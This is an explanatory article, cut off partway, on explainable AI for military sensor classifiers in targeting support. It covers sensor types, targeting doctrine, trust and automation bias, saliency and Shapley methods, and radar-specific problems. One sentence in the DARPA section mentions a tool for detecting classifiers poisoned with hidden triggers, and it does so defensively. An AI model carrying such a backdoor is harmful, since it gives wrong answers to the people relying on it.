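# Explainable AI for military sensor data and operator trust in automated targeting support

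## What is automated targeting support, and what are explanations for?

Automated targeting support is software that helps armed forces find, identify and rank possible targets, while people decide whether to attack. It takes in data from cameras, radars, sonars and radio receivers, and returns a box around an object in an image, a label such as "armoured vehicle", or a ranked list of places to look at. It is a type of decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends a classification, a priority or an action that a person may accept or reject. The US military already runs one such system, the Maven Smart System, in every combatant command (the headquarters that direct American operations by region or function), as the reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

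Most current systems use machine learning. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its answers fit a large set of labelled examples, so no engineer writes down what a tank looks like. Such a model can be very accurate but give its operators (the analyst, the legal adviser, the approving officer, the commander) no reasons they can check for its answers. The field of explainable AI tries to supply those reasons. How much they help depends partly on who receives them and at what point between the sensor and the attack.

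### What the sensors record

| Sensor | What it records | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light, from a drone, aircraft or satellite | Darkness, cloud, smoke, camouflage |
| Infrared | Heat that objects give off | Contrast drops when an object is about as warm as the ground |
| Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) | Echoes of the radar's own pulses, which a computer collects along the sensor's path and combines into an image | Works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle looks like a cluster of bright points and not like a photograph |
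| Wide-area motion imagery | Repeated pictures of an area as large as a town, so that software can follow vehicles across it | Each vehicle covers only a few pixels |
| Sonar | Sound in water: echoes of the sonar's own pulses, or the noise that vessels make | Seabed, waves and marine life add signals of their own |
| Radio receiver | Transmissions from radios, radars and telephones | An object that transmits nothing leaves no trace |

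Few people without training could tell whether a sonar return is labeled correctly, whereas almost anyone can check the label "truck" against a photograph.

### From sensor to decision

Suppose a drone with a synthetic aperture radar flies over farmland at night. A large vehicle beside a barn may be a mobile missile launcher.

Somebody first has to send the radar there. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, commanders should have an idea of what a sensor may collect before they task it. At this stage the machine processes the signal, turning thousands of echoes into an image. That image often goes to other software before any person sees it. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, a paper by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues from the defence contractor Raytheon, describes a typical arrangement. The feeds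 are too large for people to go through, so algorithms, perhaps from several vendors and of uneven accuracy, highlight possible targets, and analysts work from the highlights. This limits what explanations can do, because an explanation comes attached to an output. If the algorithm misses the vehicle by the barn, there is no output to explain, and quite possibly nobody ever looks at that corner of the image.

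Detection separates the vehicle from clutter, the part of a radar or sonar image that comes from the surroundings (here the barn, a fence, wet ground). Classification assigns the vehicle to a class. Together they make up automatic target recognition (ATR). The analyst sees a box on the image with a label and a number beside it, such as "missile launcher, 0.87". Labels can be more specific. Stramandinoli and colleagues worked with RarePlanes, a public collection of 253 satellite scenes in which people marked 14,700 aircraft by hand. A model trained on it can predict the number of engines, the type of wing, the number of tail fins or the aircraft's role.

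Identification in the military sense requires more than a label, however. The Air Force doctrine separates three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what its operators intend to do. A classifier that has learned shapes can help with the second level. Shape may not settle the other two, because both sides may own the same model of launcher, and an abandoned launcher can look much like one that is ready to fire.

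Analysts turn to other data for the rest, such as a radio intercept from the same field, an infrared image showing a warm engine, or last week's satellite photograph. Combining several sensors and sources into one picture is called fusion. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Braines and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model of data fusion in which the lower levels detect, identify and locate objects, and a higher level covers threats, intent and anomalies. Each level takes the inferences of the level below as its input, so a wrong label at the lowest level can affect every level above it. The targeting staff who receive the fused picture may see a symbol on a map instead of the radar image.

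An analyst who finds the evidence good enough proposes the vehicle as a target. Software can also propose targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, mentions systems that flag a person whose pattern of life correlates with that of people already under suspicion. In the Air Force doctrine, a proposal then goes through two checks. In vetting, staff assess how accurate the supporting intelligence is and record what an attack might harm nearby. In validation, they ask whether the attack would comply with the law of war and serve the commander's objectives. Software may contribute an estimate of collateral damage at this stage. Nominated targets then go onto a prioritised list, which the joint force commander or a delegate approves.

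For targets planned in advance, staff usually start this work 72 to 96 hours before the day of the attack. When a target appears during operations, they may have only minutes, so they do the steps in parallel. The commander may delegate the authority to engage, for example to the chief of a combat operations division. If the aircraft that detects the vehicle is itself armed, the lengthy coordination and approval may not be needed.

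The approving officer can therefore be several steps removed from the radar image. The doctrine's examples of what command posts exchange over their data links include a target's type, identification and location, but not a classifier's score or an explanation. This does not prove that scores or explanations get lost, but the officer could easily receive only a label for the target, without a score such as 0.87.

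### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). Many states share this definition in substance. Once a person activates the weapon, a sensor reading that fits a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, triggers the strike. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is. Mines meet this definition, so an autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. The ICRC treats software that aids a human decision as a separate subject.

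Blanchard and Bruun compare how errors by autonomous weapons and decision-support systems lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher will attack unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the label and acts on it. They conclude that the safeguard for decision support is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output, which explanations are supposed to help them do. The law also puts the burden on users. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

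A single machine can fall on either side of the line, depending on its mode. In the American Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. Habit can also blur the line. Little of the distinction remains if a person becomes a passive approver of whatever the software recommends, a risk that Blanchard and Bruun warn about.

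### Explanation, confidence, trust and reliance

An *explanation* is information that comes with an output, about why the system produced it or how far one can rely on it. One example is an overlay that brightens the part of the radar image where the launch rail seems to be. Stramandinoli and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an explanation must be comprehensible to people and also an accurate proxy for the system that made the decision. That is a good standard for explanations, but it is awkward as a definition because accuracy is the harder property to achieve, and much of what is called an explanation has been shown only to be comprehensible.

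A *post hoc explanation* comes from a separate calculation on a model that wasn't built to be understandable. For example, a program might blank out parts of the image one at a time and record how far the launcher score falls. An *inherently understandable model* is one whose working a person can follow directly, such as the rule "longer than ten metres and more than three axles, therefore heavy vehicle". Understandability is a matter of degree, since three rules are easy to follow and three thousand are not. Stramandinoli and colleagues prefer post hoc methods for target recognition because recognition algorithms change constantly and may be a vendor's secret, and an explainer that needs only inputs and outputs can stay in place when the model is replaced.

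The *confidence score* is the number the model attaches to its output, like the 0.87 beside the launcher. It can be treated as a probability only if the model is calibrated, which means that about 87 in 100 objects with a score near 0.87 are labeled correctly.

The remaining terms concern the person. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people about it. An analyst who rates the software six out of seven for dependability is reporting trust. *Reliance* is behaviour. The analyst relies on the software when she forwards its launcher label without opening the image, and she may do this even if she distrusts the system, because she has a long queue. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, as when she forwards a real launcher but rejects a combine harvester that the software has also labelled a launcher. *Automation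 bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. She shows it if she forwards the harvester as well, although its outline is clear in the image. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. She shows it if, after one mislabelled harvester, she overrules the software for a month and misses launchers that it had found.

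### Four purposes of an explanation

People other than analysts also want explanations. Preece and colleagues identify six kinds of recipient: those who create a system, those who run it, those who act on its outputs, those affected by the resulting decisions, those whose personal data was used to train it, and examiners such as auditors. Turek described uses for explanations throughout a system's life, from debugging a prototype to reviewing an action afterwards, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 talk about the research programme he managed at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm).

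An engineer debugging a classifier wants to find what it has wrongly learned. If the overlays on a hundred launcher images all highlight the tarmac, the training pictures probably came from too few sites. The engineer has days for this, can read raw heat maps, and can tolerate some misleading ones as long as the pattern holds. Turek gave examples where this kind of work helped. Researchers at Berkeley developed guided zoom, which compares the evidence behind a classification with evidence from the model's training. It raised accuracy on a set of aircraft images from 87.5 to 88.9 percent. A team at Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. As of September 2020, people with the tool did better than automated detectors alone.

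In acceptance testing, an armed force decides whether to take a system into service. Testers need to know under which conditions the model works or fails, such as over snow, over desert or against decoys. Explanations of single images provide that knowledge slowly, if at all. Error rates for each condition are more useful, and a global explanation may be too. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over its whole range of inputs but is less precise about any particular case.

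The analyst looking at the vehicle by the barn has one image and perhaps a minute. For her task, Stramandinoli and colleagues call for a local explanation, which covers only this output. They doubt that the common kind, which ranks pixels by importance, is good enough, since domain experts reason with named features such as a wing or a tail fin. Even an explanation she fully understands may not settle her question. Turek described a project by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare in which radiologists saw a model's classifications of collapsed lungs, with example images as explanations. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. An engineer might call that a success because they understood how the model behaves, but someone who must decide whether a lung has collapsed, or whether a vehicle is a launcher, needs to know when the model's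 answer is wrong.

After an incident, an investigator has to establish which data, model version, output and human action led to the decision. This is called traceability, and it is mostly a matter of keeping logs. Explanations can mislead the investigator in ways that would not trouble the engineer. If the contractor has retrained the model since the incident, an overlay that the investigator computes today describes the wrong model. An overlay that the analyst never saw may help show why the software erred, but it is not evidence of why she agreed with it.

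### The DARPA programme

Organised military interest in the subject began with DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Its premise, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), was that autonomous systems would be limited in their effectiveness if they could not explain their decisions to users. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an update from the programme's first year, Gunning (2017) listed what a user would want to ask: why the system did that, why not something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the first two questions concern a single output, and those about success and failure are closer to what an acceptance tester asks.

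Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, gave the aim as systems whose models and decisions end users could understand and "appropriately" trust, so raising trust alone would not have been enough. The work covered more explainable models, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. Its two problem areas were recommendations to an analyst who works through data and the actions of an autonomous machine under an operator. DARPA started from what it called a notional trade-off between performance and explainability, with deep learning (networks of many layers) at the accurate and opaque end and decision trees at the other. Teams tried three ways around it: altering deep networks to learn more explainable features, looking for other kinds of model with a more readable structure, and probing finished models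 from outside to infer a simpler approximation.

Turek reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that gave decisions alone. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make users do worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, which is encouraging for targeting, where wrong recommendations are the ones that most need catching. However, Turek's slides give no effect sizes for these findings. Turek also reports that letting users give the system advice raised trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved, but does not show whether the extra trust was deserved. Some 10,800 of the participants did the experiments unsupervised on services such as Amazon's Mechanical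 Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in conditions very different from those of an analyst assessing a possible missile launcher on a night shift.

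## How is an explanation of a sensor classifier computed?

A sensor classifier takes a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, and returns a score for each class. Most explanations divide the credit for one of those scores, such as the 0.87 for "missile launcher" beside the barn, among the parts of the image. A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts with the most credit. Some methods calculate the credit from numbers inside the model, while others use only its outputs over many runs.

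### Gradient maps

Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or something like a wheel in the later ones. Its responses at every position form a grid called a feature map, and the final layers turn these maps into class scores.

A gradient is the rate at which a score changes when a number that feeds into it changes slightly. The simplest gradient map shows this rate for every pixel. Such maps are sharp, but they barely depend on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried a refined version on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical.

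Their own method uses the last layer that still has feature maps, where filters respond to whole parts of objects and the grid still records where those parts are. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over all positions in the map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities, $A_{ij}^k$ is the response of filter $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps up and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

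$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a tiny network has two filters, each with a map of two rows and two columns. One filter responds to long straight rails and has a weight of 0.5 for "launcher". The other responds to the wide cutting bar of a combine harvester and has a weight of −0.25, because a cutting bar lowers the launcher score. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}-0.25\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.5\\0&0.25\end{bmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\;\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0.25\end{bmatrix}$$

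The overlay is brightest at the top left, where only the rail filter responded. At the bottom right, both filters responded and their effects partly cancelled. At the top right, the cutting-bar filter responded strongly, which counted against "launcher", but the overlay is as dark there as at the bottom left, where neither filter responded.

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because those pixels probably belong to other classes, and keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. That makes sense for finding a cat in a photograph, but an analyst choosing between a launcher and a harvester would want to see the top right corner, which would require a separate map for "harvester".

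Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs only one run of the model and a partial run backwards to obtain the gradients. But it requires access to the inside of the network, and its maps are coarse. In the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 pixels across, so the map cannot show the shape of a launch rail four pixels wide. To recover details such as the stripes on a tiger cat, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the coarse map by a sharp pixel-level one.

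### Masking: RISE and LIME

Someone who cannot see inside a model can still hide parts of an image and watch what happens to the score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into a saliency method, partly with support from the DARPA programme. The software starts from a coarse grid, seven cells by seven in their experiments, and switches each cell on or off at random. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, smooths the edges, shifts the result by a random number of pixels and darkens the image wherever the grid is off. The classifier then scores the masked image. After thousands of masks, the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is

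$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{s_1 M_1(\lambda)+s_2 M_2(\lambda)+\dots+s_N M_N(\lambda)}{N\,\bar{m}}$$

where $N$ is the number of masks, $s_1$ is the classifier's score for the image under the first mask, $M_1(\lambda)$ runs from 0 if that mask hides the pixel to 1 if it leaves the pixel fully visible, and $\bar{m}$ is the average share of the image that stays visible. Apart from the smoothing, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, this is the mean score over the images in which the pixel was visible.

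Suppose the barn image has just two regions, the object and the background. The launcher score is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.6 with only the object visible, 0.4 with only the background visible and 0.9 with both visible. If the masks hide each region half of the time, RISE gives the object 0.75, the average of 0.6 and 0.9, and the background 0.65, the average of 0.4 and 0.9. Half of the images in the background's average also show the object, so 0.65 is not the background's share of the score.

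RISE needs no gradients or weights, so it works on any image classifier that returns a score. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network found a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the researchers suspected that the training data contained few black sheep, a problem an engineer could act on.

Masking requires running the classifier many times. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, and the maps could still be noisy, especially when an image contained objects of different sizes. Masking also creates images unlike anything in the training data. In discussing how to test saliency maps, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may classify an oval patch on a blank background as a balloon. For a similar reason, *C-RISE* (2023), an adaptation for radar images, blurs the hidden areas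 instead of blacking them out.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also hide parts of the image, but they fit a small model to the results. Their method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the classifier's score each time. It then looks for a weighted sum $g$ that predicts these scores from a list of the visible patches, by making the following error small:

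$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z'$ lists which patches are visible, $z$ is the resulting image and $f(z)$ is the classifier's score. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ becomes less like the original image $x$, so lightly masked images get the most weight. Limiting the number of patches in the sum, to ten for one of their photographs, keeps the result readable.

LIME fits the four scores from the barn image perfectly with a sum of 0.1, plus 0.5 if the object is visible, plus 0.3 if the background is visible. The fit is perfect because the object adds 0.5 whether or not the background is there. But another classifier might return a high score only when a rail and a row of wheels are both visible. No weighted sum of separate patches can reproduce that, and LIME's weights will be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest estimating how well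 the sum fits and showing the estimate to the user, which seems like the least a targeting display should do.

LIME cannot explain some model behaviour. The LIME paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every patch is sepia, so the presence or absence of one patch does not explain the label. LIME also selects patches at random, so two runs on the same image can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves uncertainty that users should not overlook, which an ordinary overlay does not show. When LIME came out, it took about ten minutes to explain each prediction of Google's Inception image network.

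### Shapley values

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a payout among players who earned it together. For an image, the players are regions and the payout is the score. The credit for region $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all regions, $S$ is a set that leaves out region $i$, and $f(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The square bracket holds the amount that region $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction in front is easier to understand as a matter of order. If the regions appear one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the regions in $S$ appear before $i$.

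With two regions, each order has a chance of one half. The object adds 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if it appears first and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if it appears second, so its credit is 0.5. The background adds 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 if it appears first and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if it appears second, so its credit is 0.3. The credits and the starting score of 0.1 add up to the full score of 0.9.

The order matters when the regions' contributions overlap. If the score with both visible were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the object would add 0.5 when first but only 0.3 when second, for a credit of 0.4, and the background's credit would fall to 0.2. An analyst who saw only 0.4 and 0.2 could not tell that either region alone would have produced much of the increase in the score. Whether the score was 0.9 or 0.7, she also could not tell if the background's credit came from relevant evidence. The model may have used the vehicle's shadow,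 which is real evidence about its shape, or the tarmac that launchers happened to stand on in the training pictures.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among explanations that add up credits in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The credits add up to the model's score for the case being explained, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. LIME, with its usual settings, can violate the first or third property.

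The proof is sound, but it takes $f(S)$ as given, and computing $f(S)$ requires deciding what a "hidden" region looks like. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version, averages the score over the values the hidden part might have, given the visible part. This average is hard to calculate, so practical versions often assume that features vary independently, which is not true of pixels. A vehicle and its shadow change together, so software that assumes independence may score the vehicle with a shadow of the wrong shape.

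It is unclear how much this hurts in practice. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tests how well models' predictions can be rebuilt from explanations alone. When features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than a simpler method that averages predictions as one feature varies. SHAP did better on real data with dependent features. However, these tests used tabular data, and an image has far more features, most of which depend on their neighbours.

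The other obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of regions, which means four scores for two regions, over a million for twenty and about a thousand trillion for fifty. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP scores a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does. It weights the combinations so that a fit to all of them would return Shapley values. Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs. Faster versions exist for particular types of model, but they need access to the model's internals.

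### What changes for a detector

A classifier returns one set of scores for an image, but a drone operator is more likely to use a detector, which returns any number of boxes, each with a position, a label and a score. If a mask hides part of the image, a box may move, change its label or disappear, so the software needs a rule for deciding whether a box in the masked image is still the same detection. D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, compares the boxes' positions and labels and weights each mask by how well they match.

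In *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) review D-RISE and newer methods such as BODEM and D-CLOSE. They sort explanation methods for object detectors into those that perturb the input, those that use gradients or other backward passes through the network, and those based on graphs. Some methods work only with detectors of a particular design. Their Google Scholar searches for "Explainable AI" together with "Object Detection" returned about 89 publications a month for 2022 and 376 a month for the first five months of 2025, though many of these may only mention the subject. They still describe research on explaining detectors as scarce compared with research on explaining classifiers.

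*Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues, 2026) combines SHAP with YOLOv8, a fast and widely used detector, trained on a public collection of 26,315 images with twelve classes, including tanks, soldiers and civilian vehicles. The detector handles 35 frames a second on a powerful graphics card, so running it on 4,000 masked versions of a single frame would take almost two minutes, which is too slow for explaining every frame. Al-Omari and colleagues compute SHAP explanations only when the detector reports a high-priority class such as a tank, when the confidence score falls in an uncertain range such as 0.4 to 0.6, or when the operator asks.

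This is a sensible way to save computing power, but if the detector labels a real launcher "civilian vehicle" with a score of 0.9, no explanation appears unless the operator already suspects something. The article also calls SHAP comparatively light without reporting how long an explanation takes, and it leaves tests of explanation quality and operators' decisions to later work. So it is little more than evidence that people are building such displays in 2026.

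Radar researchers use the same families of method. *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images* (Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) presents a measure derived from LIME beside the classification score. *PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included the US Army Research Laboratory, shows the most influential pixels and the probabilities of the runner-up classes. These probabilities are easy to produce because the classifier already calculates them, and they may be more useful than a heat map to an officer who needs to know what else the object could be.

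### Examples, parts and counterfactuals

A heat map marks where the evidence is but leaves the viewer to work out what it means. The software can instead show reference examples, which are training images similar to the new one. To find them, it uses the long list of numbers that the network produces from each image just before the final scores. It stores these lists for the training images and displays the images whose lists are nearest to the new image's list. This takes one run of the model and a quick search, but it requires access to the network's internals and to the training images, which may be classified information.

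Reference examples can mislead an analyst in targeting. If the network has mistaken a harvester for a launcher, the numbers it computes for the harvester are probably close to those it computes for real launchers, so the analyst sees images of real launchers. These seem to confirm the classification unless she notices that her own image doesn't resemble them.

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with a limited number of typical patches, called prototypes, that it learned during training, for instance a launch rail and a driver's cab. It measures how closely some part of the image resembles each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. With similarities of 0.9 to the rail and 0.2 to the cab, and weights of 3 and 1, the launcher score is 2.9. A display can show this sum as the explanation because the model actually calculates its score that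 way. But the developer has to train the model in this form from the start, and the similarities still come from opaque layers, so two patches may count as similar although they look nothing alike to the analyst.

Explanations by named parts, also called concepts, suit the experts whom Stramandinoli and colleagues described, who think in terms of parts such as wings and tail fins. A developer can train one stage of a model to recognise the parts and a second stage to work out the class from the parts alone. The labels in the RarePlanes collection, such as the number of engines, would be enough for training. An analyst could then correct a wrong engine count and see whether the class changes. With a finished network, researchers can instead collect images with and without a part, find how the network's internal numbers shift when the part is present, and measure how much the same shift changes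 the class score. This second method requires access to the network's internals, and both methods require people to label the parts. Neither can reveal reliance on something that nobody labelled, so if the labels cover only wings and engines, the explanation will mention only those, even when the network relied on the runway.

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the answer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. For a classifier, the software searches for the input $x'$ closest to the original input $x$ that falls into another class. It can search by trial and error using only the classifier's outputs, or faster using gradients.

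The smallest change that would alter the output is easy to read for a loan decision, but for an image it is often a faint pattern spread over many pixels, which no analyst could see or interpret. Developers therefore limit the search to realistic changes, such as replacing the launch rail with the flat bed of a lorry, so the explanation depends on those limits as well as on the classifier. Rudin also objects that people often have to combine a model's output with facts the model never received. For example, a sentence about the length of the rail does not help an analyst weigh a radio intercept from the same field.

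### Rudin's case for understandable models

Except for prototypes and models that recognise parts first, the methods described so far add an explanation to a finished black box. Rudin thinks this is the wrong approach to high-stakes decisions and wants developers to build understandable models from the start. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. For example, one that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them.

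This seems too strong when applied to an engineer, who looks for a pattern across many overlays. It applies much more to the analyst, who has only one overlay and cannot tell whether it is wrong.

Even an explanation that reproduces all of a classifier's answers may use different features from the classifier. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, a simple model could reproduce a network's "launcher" labels from the type of ground even though the network used the shape of the vehicle.

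She objects that saliency maps don't show what the model does with the region it uses. In her example, a photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

The usual defence of black boxes is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth, and singles out DARPA's diagram of it, which has no units on its axes and no data behind it. In her main counterexample, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found a model with three rules that is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

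$$\text{share of cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin also describes her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Because her team could understand the models, they were able to find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

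One objection is that criminal records and cable inspections come as tables with meaningful columns, while sensor data do not. A single pixel of a radar image means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she argues that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts that interpretable models will lose more accuracy on data with very many dimensions.

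Experiments have given mixed results on whether interpretable models are less accurate. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, required developers to rebuild the network so that each class score was a weighted sum of feature maps. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, this raised the error rate on a large set of photographs from 30.4 to 33.4 percent. That is a real loss, although it was measured on one old network and the change provided only a heat map. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two other studies. Opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin in a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, while a study of public policy problems found no direct trade-off.

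None of these comparisons used radar, infrared or sonar images, so they cannot show how much accuracy an understandable model would lose in target recognition. Such a model may also be only partly understandable. Anyone can follow a rule about length and axles, but another component has to find the axles in the image, and today this is usually a deep network.

Rudin makes two proposals that one can accept without accepting her general argument. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an understandable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate understandable models are on the same task. Vendors have little reason to volunteer that figure, since a simple model that anyone can copy is hard to sell. An armed force could ask for it during acceptance testing, on its own images, to learn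 how much more accurate the black box is.

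## What is different about explaining radar, infrared and sonar data?

An analyst can usually tell whether a heat map on a photograph has marked sensible evidence, such as a launch rail. On a radar image, the highlighted patch may cover a few dots that she cannot match to any part of a vehicle. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues write in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that radar images require specialised operators and that an untrained person cannot tell targets apart in them.

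### What a radar image shows

A synthetic aperture radar image records how strongly each spot reflects the radar's pulses back to the sensor. A large flat panel can look dark because it reflects the pulse away from the sensor, while a small corner between two plates can send it straight back and be one of the brightest points in the image. A vehicle therefore looks like a cluster of bright points, which engineers call scattering centres. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) contrasts these with the continuous texture and contours of a photograph.

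*Perspective on Explainable SAR Target Recognition*, a Chinese review by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), lists further differences. Parts of an object can be missing from the image. The top of a tall object can appear displaced towards the radar, because its echo arrives before the echo from the base. The image also contains speckle, a grain that forms because each pixel combines echoes from many small reflectors, such as blades of grass, and these echoes partly reinforce and partly cancel each other. Grain in a photograph can indicate what a surface is made of, but the speckle pattern changes with the radar's viewing direction, so an overlay that highlights particular grains may mean that the network has memorised noise.

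The bright points on the vehicle change with the viewing angle too. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect on ATRNet-STAR, a newer public dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. Networks trained at a single depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) scored 83 to 89 percent at that angle, but averaged 58 percent at 15 degrees away from it, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

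A second experiment is more worrying for targeting. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but on images of another ten types only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network classified 9 percent of the test images of those ten types correctly, against 22 percent when it was trained on no images at the test angle. It labelled almost 90 percent of them as one of the other 30 types. Shaya calls such errors confident, although the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence scores.

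A heat map could not reveal this problem, since it might highlight the vehicle accurately even when the label was wrong. Shaya suggests a simpler check. The sensor already records its viewing angle, so software can find the reference image closest to that angle for each candidate class and pass the case to an analyst when the difference is large. An explanation such as "No reference image of a launcher within 30 degrees of this view" would probably help the analyst studying the vehicle by the barn more than a heat map would.

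### The dispute over MSTAR

Much of the argument about what radar classifiers use to identify targets concerns MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles, including tanks, a rocket launcher and a bulldozer. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released it in the late 1990s. In the standard test, a network learns from images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks have scored about 99 percent on this test for several years.

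But the vehicles stood on flat grassland, and the training and test images share much of their background clutter. Grass reflects radar differently depending on its height and water content, so a network can learn to identify a tank by the grass around it. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting the shared clutter, and warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions.

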